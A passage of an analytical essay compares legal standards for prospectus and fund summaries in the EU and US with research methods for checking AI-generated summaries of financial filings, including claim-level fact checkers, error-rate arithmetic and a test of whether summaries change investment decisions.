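In its *Technical advice concerning civil prospectus liability* (2025), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, advised the European Commission to leave Article 11 unchanged. Of the 20 respondents to its call for evidence, 11 preferred the existing system and eight supported reform. Many thought that taxes, administrative burdens and differences in investment culture did more to hold back cross-border offers. ESMA added that harmonising national liability laws would take a long time because they are complex and some are centuries old.

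The review is weak evidence of how well the summary rule works, because ESMA asked market participants 11 questions and national regulators 15, and none was about the summary. It does show that the same faulty summary could have quite different consequences in different countries. Regulators in 25 countries reported some form of negligence standard and five reported strict liability, which requires no fault; some reported both. Time limits for a claim range from six months to 30 years. Estonia and Latvia require only negligence when information in a prospectus is wrong, but intent when information is missing. An investor misled by a missing qualifier might therefore have a much weaker case there than one misled by a wrong number.

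ESMA's annex *Civil liability regimes in EEA Member States* (2025) contains the regulators' own answers. The German entry lists, among the things a defendant can prove to avoid liability, that the claim rests solely on the summary, "but only if" the summary is misleading, incorrect or inconsistent with the rest of the document. Taken literally, this would protect only summaries with those faults. The EU rule has "unless" in place of "but only if", so the entry almost certainly contains an error of paraphrase or translation. ESMA warns readers not to treat the annex as legal guidance, and a reader could find this error only by checking the statute.

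### Labels and links on company websites

The US approach puts more weight on presentation. The SEC's *Commission Guidance on the Use of Company Web Sites* (2008) covers summaries that companies post for investors, such as a page of charts drawn from the annual accounts. The SEC thought these could be particularly helpful for long or complex information. Its worry was that an investor might not realise that a summary was incomplete, and it suggested four remedies:

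- a title that identifies the text as a summary or overview;
- an explanation of what the text is and where to find the detail;
- links to the detail close to the summary;
- a layered layout, in which readers click from an overview down to the detail.

These are suggestions, and the SEC did not prescribe what a website summary must contain. The antifraud rules still apply, including the rule on half-truths, and the SEC does not accept a disclaimer alone as protection. Its example is a company that links to the one favourable analyst report on its prospects when all the others are negative. Even if a notice says that the link leads to a third party's work, readers may infer that the company endorses the report. By the same logic, calling a page a "summary" would not excuse a company for including only the good news.

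A link can also have legal effect. The SEC compares linked documents to papers in the same envelope, so it may treat a summary and the detail behind it as delivered to the investor together. An AI tool could easily adopt all four techniques, but the link would help only readers who followed it.

### The summary prospectus for US mutual funds

For mutual funds, the SEC went further and let a summary replace the full prospectus as the document investors receive. It adopted the change in *Enhanced Disclosure and New Prospectus Delivery Option for Registered Open-End Management Investment* (2009), when investors could choose from more than 8,000 funds and critics had complained that fund prospectuses were too long and complicated.

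The change created Rule 498, whose current text is in *Summary Prospectuses for open-end management investment companies* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. The summary prospectus must contain certain items from the SEC's registration form for funds, such as the fund's objective, fees, risks and past performance. The items must follow the form's order, and the summary can't include anything else from the form. The information must be the same as in the corresponding part of the full prospectus, so the fund has little room to introduce errors by paraphrasing.

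The summary must also include a web address that leads directly to the full prospectus, not just to the fund's home page or the SEC's filing database. Readers must be able to move directly between each section of the summary and the related detail in the prospectus, or between the summary and the prospectus's table of contents. The fund must send a free paper copy within three business days to anyone who asks for one.

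Breaches of these duties have different consequences. If the full prospectus is not online, sending the summary generally does not meet the fund's legal duty to deliver a prospectus, though the rule allows for temporary outages. If the summary differs from the full prospectus, or the fund is slow to send copies, the fund has broken the rule, but sending the summary still counts as delivery.

A fund may also incorporate the full prospectus into the summary by reference. The law then treats the information in the prospectus as conveyed to investors by the time they receive the summary, whether or not they open the longer document. But the fund cannot use incorporation by reference for information that the rule requires in the summary itself, such as its fees.

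### AI summaries that brokers show to clients

Issuers and funds summarise their own documents, but brokers often summarise other people's, much as an AI tool does. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokers, and its *2210. Communications with the Public* sets standards for what they write to investors. A broker may not omit "any material fact or qualification" if the omission would make the communication misleading in context. Unlike Rule 10b-5, this provision explicitly mentions qualifications and does not require intent or recklessness. The rule also forbids a broker to distribute anything that it "knows or has reason to know" is false or misleading.

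Both provisions apply regardless of how the broker produced the text. In its 2024 Regulatory Notice 24-09, FINRA reminded firms that its rules are technology-neutral and apply to generative AI, whether a firm builds its own tool or uses someone else's. The communication does not have to be about securities, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra.

Suppose a broker's app displays "revenue rose 12%" next to the invented company's filing without mentioning that the contract ended. The broker has probably broken the rule, even if none of its employees read the summary, because the ban on misleading omissions has no exception for brokers that did not know about the omission. A broker whose own tests showed that the tool often drops qualifiers would also have reason to know.

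The level of supervision a broker must give the summary depends on the audience. FINRA's *Communications with the Public* divides written communications into retail communications, institutional communications and correspondence. A written communication that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, and a qualified supervisor must normally approve it before use. Prior approval is practical for one summary shown to every client, but not for thousands that a model writes on demand.

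A broker can avoid prior approval in two ways. Material does not need approval if it makes no investment recommendation and does not promote the broker's products or services, which would include many plain summaries of filings. A summary written for a single client looks more like correspondence, the category for communications sent to 25 or fewer retail investors. Either way, the broker must still supervise and review what it sends, and the same content standards apply. A broker could therefore offer AI summaries without having a person read each one first, but would still be responsible for a misleading omission in any of them.

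The rule binds only FINRA's member firms, however, so it does not cover an AI company whose chatbot an investor uses directly. Its content standards apply to written communications and public appearances, such as seminars and broadcast interviews, but not to private telephone calls. So they do not cover a summary that an adviser reads privately before calling a client, although other rules govern the advice. FINRA can discipline a firm that breaks its rules, but US courts have generally not let investors sue over a breach.

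### Should the law presume that readers have the full document?

The four sets of rules differ most in how far they let a summary depend on its source.

| | Who writes the summary | Who answers for it | Required contents | Is the reader presumed to have the full document? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU prospectus summary | Issuer or offeror | Those responsible for the summary | Fixed list, in a fixed order | Largely: liability depends on reading the two together |
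| SEC website guidance | Company | Company | None prescribed | Partly, if there is a link nearby |
| Rule 498 | Fund | Fund | Fixed list, in a fixed order | Yes, for information incorporated by reference |
| FINRA Rule 2210 | Broker | Broker | None prescribed, but no misleading omissions | No: the test is the context of the material presented |

The presumption makes short summaries possible. A seven-page summary cannot include everything in a 300-page prospectus, and if courts judged the summary alone, lawyers would add caveats until it was no easier to use than the prospectus. The presumption also lets readers choose how much to read. The SEC wanted visitors to company websites to get information at whatever level of detail they find satisfactory, and an investor who stops at the overview has chosen to do so. Finally, the presumption keeps one text authoritative. If the summary and the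 prospectus each stood alone, investors could dispute which of the company's two official accounts counted.

Investors in Germany and Belgium may recover money for an error in a prospectus they never opened, because they do not have to prove that they read it. In Germany, a defendant can avoid liability by proving that the investor did not buy on the basis of the prospectus, but the burden of proof is on the defendant. In Belgium, if an investor shows that false information could have raised the purchase price, courts presume that it caused the loss.

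The presumption that investors have read the full prospectus may often be false, and lawmakers have acted as though they know it. The EU requires summaries mainly for ordinary investors, and the SEC introduced the summary prospectus amid complaints that the full one was too hard to use. It is odd to create a short document for people who are unlikely to read the long one and then treat them as if they had read it. ESMA mentions a court decision that the average investor can be expected to read a prospectus, but that ruling is about what investors ought to do. Evidence is needed to show how often readers go back to a source. The presumption also makes the reader bear the harm of a misleading summary, even though the reader is badly placed to notice the fault and the writer could have prevented it with one more sentence.

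AI summaries deserve the presumption less than any of these official documents do. The issuer of a prospectus writes both the source and the summary, follows a list of required contents, names the people responsible and submits the whole document to a regulator. An investor who asks a chatbot about a filing may get none of these safeguards, though the chatbot may provide a link. A link to the top of a 300-page file is little help to an investor who does not know what the summary left out.

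Rule 498 is a sensible compromise because it lets a fund leave detail to the full prospectus but requires the summary to include every item on a set list. An AI summary could likewise leave background and detail to the source, with links to the relevant passages, but evaluators would judge its claims and their qualifiers as they appear in the summary alone. The summary would then have to mention the ended contract with the 12% figure, even if it linked to the filing. A list of required items would be harder to write for AI summaries. The SEC could write one for mutual funds because they resemble each other, but court judgments and patient records vary much more, and standard headings would not cover every fact like the ended contract.

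## Checking each claim of a summary against the source

Researchers who study summarisation mostly use a simpler standard than any of these legal rules: the source must support every claim in the summary. It does not require a summary to include any particular content, so nobody has to list required items or decide which facts are material. That makes it the easiest standard to automate, and many published error rates for AI summaries come from some version of it.

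### From word overlap to supported claims

Researchers long graded AI summaries by how many words and phrases they shared with a human summary of the same text, but this is a poor measure of faithfulness. In 2020 Maynez and colleagues found unsupported material in more than 70% of the one-sentence AI summaries they studied, and some faulty summaries still scored well on word overlap. Textual entailment, a test of whether someone who accepts the source must also accept the summary, better matched people's judgments of faithfulness. Many claim checkers still use some form of this test.

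Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned the idea into a score. They had three AI systems write biographies of 183 people, split the text into short statements of one fact each, and paid freelancers to check the statements against Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score for a text is:

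score = supported claims ÷ all claims

A summary with 19 supported claims out of 20 therefore scores 95%. The method is still useful, but ChatGPT's score of 58% doesn't show how well current models summarise a document they are given, because it came from a 2023 model writing from memory.

Min and colleagues listed three assumptions behind the score: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not conflict with itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these meet the assumptions fairly well. Company filings often don't meet them. People can disagree about whether a filing supports "a strong year", and a wrong revenue figure matters more than a wrong job title. A company may also restate an earlier year's figures, leaving two official numbers for the same item. *CHI* (2026) similarly criticizes single scores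 for treating a summary with three wrong names the same as one with three wrong numbers.

### How a claim checker works, step by step

*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a widely used small checker, gives the example of a summarised television interview. According to the summary, some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but experts disagree. In the transcript, the expert accepted weather as an excuse but not labour problems.

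The checker first splits the sentence into claims. Here there are four: the airlines' view on weather, their view on labour, and the experts' disagreement with each. The number of claims depends on which model does the splitting. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted about 22 claims from the average article, while five other models extracted 14 to 16. One unsupported claim would lower the score to 95% with 22 claims but to 93% with 14, so scores from different splitters aren't comparable. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a system for checking answers about company filings, avoided this problem by splitting every system's output with the same prompt.

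Next, the checker restores missing context. A claim such as "it rose 12%" can't be checked until the checker knows what rose, at which company and over what period. Financial claims need particular care. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, matched each claim to its evidence by company, period, definition, accounting basis, scope and units before comparing the numbers. Without this step, a checker could mark a correct quarterly figure as wrong because it differs from the full-year one.

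The checker then looks for the passages or table cells that bear on the claim. If it doesn't find the right passage, a supported claim will look unsupported, and it will miss some real errors. In a trial of FinGround, financial analysts caught 27 errors that the system missed, and 15 of these were in calculated figures whose inputs lay outside the passages the system had retrieved. A claim that a company did not disclose something is even harder to check, because confirming it requires searching the whole document.

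Some checkers must quote the passage they rely on, and a simple program then checks whether the quotation appears in the source. *FinVerify* (2026), a checker for financial AI agents, discards any quotation that does not appear in the evidence. The matching can't be too literal, though. According to *From Prompt to Variable* (2026), a study of AI-extracted data from company filings, 50.6% of the quotations that ten models took from the management's discussion and analysis (MD&A) section matched the source exactly. The share rose to 95.6% once the test ignored differences in spacing, typography and capital letters.

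After finding the evidence, the checker usually decides whether the source supports each claim, contradicts it, or does neither. MiniCheck merges the last two verdicts into "unsupported" because contradictions were rare in its test data. Checking calculated figures also requires arithmetic. FinGround picks one of 47 formula templates, such as the one for gross margin, and recalculates the figure using inputs from the filing's tables. It allows a 0.5% difference for rounding.

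Finally, the checker combines the verdicts. In the airline example, the source supports three of the sentence's four claims but not the claim that experts disagree about the weather, so the sentence scores 75%. A stricter rule would fail the sentence, or the whole summary, for one unsupported claim. For authoritative documents, listing the failed claims next to the relevant passages is probably most useful, because a score alone does not show readers which claims failed. The analysts who tried FinGround most valued explanations of this kind, which set the source's figure beside the conflicting one in the answer.

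### Small trained checkers and large judges

A developer can train a small model just to check claims or prompt a large general model to do it. The large model needs no special training, but checking claims one by one takes many calls. In the FActScore data, biographies of 110 to 150 words contained 26 to 41 facts each, so checking every fact against five documents took 130 to 205 judgments.

MiniCheck was an attempt to cut that cost. Its main model is small by current standards, with 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Real examples of subtle errors are scarce, so the developers used GPT-4 to generate them. GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact in a claim depended on two sentences together, then rewrote each document without one of the two, which usually left the claim unsupported. MiniCheck's model was trained on about 14,000 of these examples and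 21,000 existing ones. It matched GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

It reached that accuracy by judging whole sentences without splitting them into separate facts, so splitting seems optional for detecting errors. Splitting is still useful for locating them, since a reader who learns that the airline sentence failed would want to know which part was wrong.

The cost difference has persisted. In *FaithLens* (2025), running the tests cost $15.30 with GPT-5.2 and $0.10 with the paper's own eight-billion-parameter checker. Neither amount would matter to an investor who checks one summary, but a broker that shows summaries of every filing to every client might check them only if the checker is cheap.

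Large judges can also favour text by their own model family and give different answers to the same question, even at settings meant to remove randomness. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) therefore repeated its checks three times and used only summaries by other models when it tested the judges against human labels. Adding a second judge is a weaker safeguard than it seems because, as *From Prompt to Variable* points out, two judges can share a misreading, and their agreement then hides it. That paper's audit of loan terms in company filings sampled 220 filings in which four models had all found no threshold of the relevant kind. A fuller reading found such a threshold in 16 of them, and every miss came from a rule that the four models' shared software had applied.

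### How accurate the checkers are

The usual test is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of data sets in which people have labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. Checkers are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it flags. Plain accuracy would be misleading. If 3% of claims are unsupported, a checker that approves everything is 97% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the same as random guessing.

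GPT-4o, released in May 2024, averaged 75.9% as a judge in *HalluGuard* (2025). Its results on individual data sets ranged from 59.6% to 86.5%, with 68.1% and 76.8% on the two sets of news summaries. Newer judges are probably better, but the benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, is too noisy to measure very high accuracy. *FaithLens* cites an audit that found that 9.1% of the examples across LLM-AggreFact and a second benchmark were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. Unless the data were cleaned, even a perfect checker would appear to make mistakes.

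More recent open models do fairly well at checking plain summaries. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), one person labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing any model's labels. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model, disagreed with that person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the data set, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. Some of these disagreements may be the person's mistakes, since no one else labelled the sentences.

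Whether a checker catches an error depends as much on the type of error as on the choice of checker. A 2026 overview, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, concludes that checkers catch coarse errors such as swapped names and reversed negatives, but that shifted quantities, reversed causes and reordered events remain hard to detect reliably. These harder errors are common in filings, which consist largely of quantities and comparisons over time.

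Checkers built for finance address part of this. Guo and colleagues tested their checker, FinGround, on 4,847 claims from 1,200 answers about filings. They measured F1, which combines the share of errors a checker catches with the share of its flags that are right. FinGround scored 91.4%. FActScore's general method scored 76.7%, largely because it cannot redo arithmetic from a table. GPT-4o scored higher than both, at 95.0%, but it was also used to train FinGround and help write the test answers, so the comparison may favour both GPT-4o and FinGround. On 200 examples that three finance experts labelled independently, FinGround scored 90.8%, which suggests that the bias is small.

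FinGround's main weakness was near misses. It caught only 71.4% of errors where the wrong number was within 5% of the right one. This is worrying for summaries because readers also find these errors the hardest to notice. Restated figures caused 31% of its false alarms, as expected given the assumption that a source never conflicts with itself.

*FinVerify* found a similar advantage for explicit financial rules over a general judge. On a test of financial reasoning by AI agents, 46.8% of the answers were correct before any checking. Of the answers a language model judge accepted, 56.4% were correct, compared with 76.7% of those *FinVerify* accepted. The agents' tasks were much harder than summarising one filing, so the absolute numbers do not carry over, but the judge added little by itself.

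A checker that cannot see the source does worse. *From Tokens to Semantics*, a September 2026 study by researchers at the bank BNY, had models summarise 171 invented financial texts. The texts aimed to provoke ten kinds of error:

- attributing a fact to the wrong company or person;
- getting a number wrong;
- losing or reversing a negative;
- confusing the order or dates of events;
- inventing a cause;
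- drawing an inference that the text does not support;
- inventing a detail;
- merging two separate claims;
- omitting a qualifier;
- generalising too broadly.

*From Tokens to Semantics* then tested 13 ways to detect the errors from signs of the model's uncertainty, such as whether it gives different answers when asked repeatedly. In 99% of the faulty cases, all the repeated summaries meant roughly the same thing, so there was no disagreement to detect. At best, the methods ranked a faulty summary as more suspicious than a faithful one 75% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 61% with GPT-4.1-mini, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the reference labels are probably wrong, because they came from two judgments by GPT-4.1 and the study counted a summary as faulty if either found an error. Even so, when a model confidently repeats an error, its answers show no uncertainty to detect, so the error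 can only be found by comparing the summary with the source.

### Error rates of current models on financial documents

The best models now read financial tables well, though not perfectly. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) hid 2,406 numbers in the text of annual reports from 453 large US companies and asked models to restore them from the tables and surrounding sentences. Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9%, while some small open models restored less than half. Claude got 97.0% of the numbers it could copy from a single cell, but 82.6% of those that required comparing periods or categories. Only ten numbers needed a longer calculation, too few for a firm conclusion.

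In one example, the wrong answer and the right one both look reasonable to a reader who does not have the source table. A property fund had bought 90% of a venture that paid $62.1 million for a shopping centre, and models had to supply a hidden number, the price of the fund's stake. Two leading models answered $55.9 million, which is 90% of $62.1 million. Gemini worked out from the table that a mortgage had paid for most of the purchase, and correctly answered $20.2 million.

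The FAITH test covers only numbers that three leading models had all judged possible to work out. This filter removed many of the hardest cases, and the same three models then took the test, so their scores were probably inflated. But all the models tested are now more than a year old, and current ones would very likely do better. The test also measures only how well models recover a number that somebody else chose to report, not how they choose and phrase their own claims.

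Models have particular trouble with comparisons across documents. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 7,500 questions about SEC filings. Compared with questions about a single document, accuracy was 14.35% lower on questions comparing companies and 18.6% lower on questions tracking one company over several years. The test used questions with set answers rather than summaries, but a summary of a quarterly report usually compares the results with an earlier period. The drop suggests that such claims deserve more checking than figures the model only has to copy.

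In November 2026, Luo and colleagues published the test that comes closest to real summaries. Four AI agents wrote 1,440 investment memos of about 1,000 words each on 30 large companies over 12 quarters, using only official documents such as the 10-Q and the earnings release. An automated checker then compared 77,272 claims with the same documents. The documents contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, depending on the agent, according to the checker. People reviewed 200 of these verdicts and confirmed 94%.

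Besides the contradictions, there were 5% to 11% of claims that the checker could not settle. It marked another 27% to 42% as "partially verified", meaning that it had confirmed the main point but not some value, comparison or qualifier. Among factual claims, the four agents score between 41% and 59% if only fully verified claims count as supported, and between 87% and 91% if partially verified ones count too. The higher range is probably more accurate, because the checker uses fixed matching rules and often fails on unusual phrasing. The paper leaves the results of its audit of the "verified" verdicts blank, so the number of errors that the checker marked as verified is unknown.

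### Small error rates add up over a whole summary

A reader relies on a whole summary, and even a low error rate per claim can leave a mistake in many summaries. Suppose that each claim has a 3% chance of being unsupported and that errors are independent of one another. The chance that all 20 claims in a summary are supported is 0.97 multiplied by itself 20 times, which is 0.54. The chance of at least one unsupported claim is the remainder, 46%. In general, with *n* claims and an error rate of *p*, it is:

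1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Reducing that 46% to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.26% per claim, or one claim in 390. Halving the error rate from 3% to 1.5% is real progress, but 26% of 20-claim summaries would still contain an error.

The memos show that real errors are not independent. The fourth column below gives the formula's result for each agent's average number of claims and rate of contradicted claims.

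| Agent | Claims per memo | Contradicted claims | Memos with an error, if independent | Memos with an error, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 37% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41% |

The formula is only slightly too pessimistic for three of the agents, but much too pessimistic for Codex, because its errors are concentrated in fewer memos. Codex's faulty memos contained three contradicted claims on average, compared with about one and a half for the other agents. A third of Codex's errors were false statements that a company had not disclosed some figure, and one memo on Home Depot repeated such a mistake in three sections.

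So the agent with the highest error rate per claim also produced the most memos without any contradiction. Someone choosing a tool by the usual per-claim error rate would reject Codex, while someone who discards any memo with an error might prefer it. A good test report would give both figures and the typical number of errors in a faulty summary. None of these figures measures how serious the errors are. A contradicted claim may be a mistake in a minor percentage or a company's profit reported as a loss.

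### Why most of a checker's flags can be wrong

When few claims are unsupported, most of the claims a checker flags can be false alarms. Suppose 30 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and a checker catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Its balanced accuracy is 85%, well above GPT-4o's average on LLM-AggreFact, but it flags 97 supported claims and only 24 unsupported ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
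|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Supported claims | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| Total | 121 | 879 | 1,000 |

The checker raises 121 flags, of which 24, or about one in five, are right. The checker is working as expected, but supported claims so outnumber unsupported ones that wrongly flagging 10% of them produces more than three times as many false flags as there are unsupported claims.

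Catching more errors would hardly raise the share of flags that are right. Even if the checker found all 30, only 30 of its 127 flags would be right, or 24%. Cutting the false alarms from 10% to 2% instead would raise the share to 55%. This is why results from tests with many planted errors can mislead. In Guo and colleagues' test, nearly 93% of FinGround's flags were right, but roughly a fifth of the claims were unsupported. If only 3% were unsupported, and FinGround caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates, around 60% of its flags would be right.

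A checker whose flags are mostly wrong can still be worth using if somebody reviews them. In the example, a person would review 121 claims instead of 1,000. If that person corrected all 24 real errors, six unsupported claims would remain, and the chance of an error in a 20-claim summary would fall from 46% to about 11%. But the reviewer may get used to dismissing flags. FinGround's analysts overrode its verdicts at a steady rate of about 6% over four weeks, with no sign of growing fatigue, but this is limited evidence from a short trial with 24 people at one firm.

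The choice is harder without a reviewer, because software that deleted every flagged claim would remove 97 accurate statements along with 24 bad ones, and some of those accurate statements might qualify other statements.

### A missing qualifier passes the test

Checking each claim in a summary against the source does not detect omissions, even with better checkers. A summary that contains only "revenue rose 12%" scores 100%, and so does one that also mentions the ended contract, so the score does not favor the second.

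The test may favour the worse summary. Each additional claim is another chance of error, so a model can score better by writing less, as Min and colleagues acknowledged. Checkers also handle cautious wording badly. Words such as "approximately" and "roughly" accounted for 52% of FinGround's false alarms. Training a summariser to satisfy such a checker could therefore teach it to drop hedges, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

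Splitting a summary into claims adds to the problem because the checker judges "revenue rose 12%" and the statement about the contract separately, discarding the "but" that connected them. Every verdict would be the same if the summary put the growth in its first line and the contract in its last, under another heading.

*From Tokens to Semantics* gives an example in which a 12% rise in the use of digital advice tools among retail clients in Asia-Pacific could become a 12% rise in general. A checker can catch that error because the limit is part of the claim, whereas the ended contract is not. Luo and colleagues' "partially verified" label doesn't help either, because it covers qualifiers that the memo includes but the checker can't confirm, not qualifiers that the memo left out.

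Defenders of the standard can point out that it was not meant to measure omissions. Min and colleagues wrote that their score captures precision (how much of what a text states is right) and not recall (how much of what it should state is there), and they left recall to later work. On this view, a second test for missing content would fill the gap. That is reasonable, but a summary that kept the revenue figure and left out the contract could still do well on both tests if the second one only counted important facts.

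Another possible defence is to read "support" more broadly. If "revenue rose 12%" leads a reader to believe that the business is growing at that pace, a checker could find that belief unsupported by the filing. This would bring the test close to the law on half-truths, but it would also make the test much less workable. When two freelancers checked the same biography for Min and colleagues, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, because they only had to decide whether Wikipedia supported a short, plain statement. People would surely agree less often about what a sentence leads a typical investor to believe.

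The best defence of checking each claim is that it sets a minimum standard. A summary with a false dividend or an invented acquisition is unacceptable however well it handles its qualifiers, and current checkers can find many such errors with little effort. A developer can then ask, for each claim that passes, whether the source contains a fact that would change how a reader understands it. This is a narrower question than what the whole summary should have contained, because the checker only has to look for facts that bear on that claim.

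But false alarms are a problem for that question too. Long filings contain some caveat on almost everything, so a checker that flagged every claim with a related caveat would flag most of the summary. To pick out the caveats that matter, it would need some measure of what matters to a reader.

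## Summaries of quarterly reports that changed investment decisions

In June 2026, Lee and colleagues tested summaries of company disclosures by having AI models make one investment judgment from the full disclosure and another from its summary. A summary failed if the two judgments differed. They call this standard information fidelity, though *decision preservation* is a plainer name. Under this standard, an invented fact or a missing qualifier matters only if it changes what the reader would do.

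### How the test works

The documents were 300 MD&A (management's discussion and analysis) sections from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present their results and take questions from analysts. They came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US firms, and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. An AI model reduced each document to exactly 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length. The number of bullets was fixed so that a method couldn't do better just by writing more.

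Lee and colleagues then used two small, cheap models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, to stand in for the investor. Each model read either the full text or the bullets and estimated how the disclosure would change an investor's expectations for the share over the next quarter. It assigned probabilities to three outcomes: bearish (a return below −5%), neutral (between −5% and +5%) and bullish (above +5%). The instructions were to rely on the text alone and ignore the share price and any prior knowledge of the company. The researchers averaged three runs for each text and took the most probable outcome as the decision.

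The *decision flip rate* is the share of documents for which the summary leads to a different decision from the full text. If that happens for 3 filings out of 10, the rate is 30%. This figure doesn't show how far the probabilities moved, so the researchers also calculated the *total variation distance* (TVD). It adds up the changes in the three probabilities, ignoring their signs, and halves the total:

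TVD = ½ × (|change in bearish| + |change in neutral| + |change in bullish|)

Halving avoids counting the same probability twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. The result is 0 if nothing moves and 1 if all the probability moves to outcomes that had none before. Here are three made-up companies, with probabilities in the order bearish, neutral, bullish:

| Company | From the full text | From the summary | Flip? | TVD |
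|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.40, 0.50 | Yes | 0.40 |
| B | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | No | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30, 0.36, 0.34 | 0.30, 0.34, 0.36 | Yes | 0.02 |

Company A could be the invented filing, with a summary that includes the 12% growth but omits the ended contract. Company B's summary made the reader much more confident but didn't change the decision. Company C's summary had very little effect on the reader's confidence, but the reader had been nearly undecided, so even that small shift changed the decision. The decision flipped for two of the three companies, and the average total variation distance (TVD) is about 0.21.

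A model's answers vary, so some decisions would change even without a summary. As a control, Lee and colleagues had each model read the full text again and counted how many decisions changed.

### How often the decision changed

Rereading the full text changed the decision for 7.0% of the 300 MD&A sections, while reading the summary instead changed it for 31.5%. For earnings calls, the rates were 5.7% and 24.9%. The average TVD was about three times as high with summaries for both kinds of document, at 0.153 compared with 0.050 for MD&A sections and 0.128 compared with 0.041 for calls.

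The 7.0% is an average across two models. The spread that Lee and colleagues report implies that one changed its decision on about 11% of the sections and the other on about 3%. Even 11% is far below the flip rates for summaries, which were 33.0% with Gemini as the reader and 29.9% with Claude.

In a smaller test on 150 documents, the researchers varied the summary length from 5 to 40 bullets. The probabilities shifted less with longer summaries, but flips remained well above the rereading level even at 40 bullets.

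Lee and colleagues tried four models as summarisers, and each produced more than twice as many flips as rereading did. On average, summaries from two of the models led to the same decision for only about 75% of the documents. Some models' summaries made decisions more bullish, while others made them more bearish. An investor's view of a company may therefore depend partly on which model summarised the filing, and the investor could not tell this from a single summary.

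The wording of the request probably raised the flip rate. The summariser had to put exactly one fact in each bullet, so "Revenue rose 12%, but nine points of that came from a contract that has ended" would break the rules. The contract would need its own bullet, and the summariser might use that bullet for another fact in the filing. Few people ask a chatbot for a summary this way, so 31.5% may overstate how often ordinary summaries would change a decision.

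### The facts that went missing

To find out what the summaries had lost, Lee and colleagues split the documents into separate facts and had a language model sort them into three groups. Headline facts carry the main investment signal, such as a rise in revenue. Context facts affect how a headline fact should be interpreted, and include caveats, comparisons with an earlier period, causes, and signs that a gain will not last. The remaining facts are boilerplate, such as general descriptions of the business.

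Context made up 25% of the facts in the MD&A sections but 9% of those in the summaries. If facts had been dropped at random, its share would have stayed near 25%. Call transcripts are shorter, so more of their content fits into 20 bullets, and their summaries kept most of the context.

To test whether the missing context caused the flips, the researchers took the summaries that had changed a decision, added back some of the omitted context facts, and had the model read them again. For MD&A sections, this restored the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate facts, or facts picked at random from the same filing, restored it in 16% to 19%. Some of those recoveries are probably due to chance, since a few flips would disappear on any second reading. For calls, adding context restored 33% of the decisions, and adding the other facts restored 19% to 27%.

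For MD&A sections, restoring context recovered about 20 percentage points more of the flipped decisions than restoring other facts did, which is good evidence that missing context matters. But 63% of the flips remained after context was restored, and Lee and colleagues do not report a separate test that restored missing headline facts. A summary may also change a decision because it omits a second piece of news, because it gives too much weight to a minor one, or because the decision was a close call.

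The loss of context closely resembles the half-truth in securities law. The labelling model had to label something as context if a reader would interpret the headline differently without it, and courts judge omissions by nearly the same standard. The ended contract would clearly count as context, so the decision test could catch an omission that claim checking misses.

The decision test doesn't test directly for half-truths, though. A summary that gave only the dividend could also cause a flip, even if leaving out revenue made nothing in it misleading. Catching both half-truths and other omissions is an advantage when people read the summary in place of the filing. In another respect, the test is more lenient than the law. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries* that a fact can be material even if it would not have changed the shareholder's vote, whereas a flip requires the decision to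 change. TVD partly makes up for this because it also registers smaller shifts.

### A better prompt and an audit

Lee and colleagues tried two main remedies. The simpler one was to change the prompt. They still asked for 20 bullets and a summary of about the same length, but told the summariser to keep whatever gives a number its meaning, such as the previous year's figure or management's guidance. They also told it to include caveats only if they materially changed the interpretation, which is sensible because a summary that kept every caveat would be useless.

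In the second remedy, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each summarized the same document using the improved prompt. An AI agent compared the two summaries, searched the source for the points on which they differed, and read short passages around each match. It had to make at least four such checks. It then chose the summary that overstated the source less or, if they overstated it to a similar degree, the one that covered more of the relevant passages. The agent could not edit the summary it chose, because in early trials its edits tended to remove context that the summary had preserved.

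An earnings call by the defence company Lockheed Martin shows how the audit can help. Managers described Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, as an opportunity they could not yet quantify. They also warned that older programmes could still have further problems, despite the charges already taken on them. One summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and omitted the warning. The agent chose the other summary, which kept both qualifications. The Gemini reader was neutral after reading the full transcript or the second summary, but bullish after reading the first. The prompt had asked both summarisers to preserve qualifiers, so that instruction alone was not enough here.

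| What the model read | Flips, MD&A sections | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
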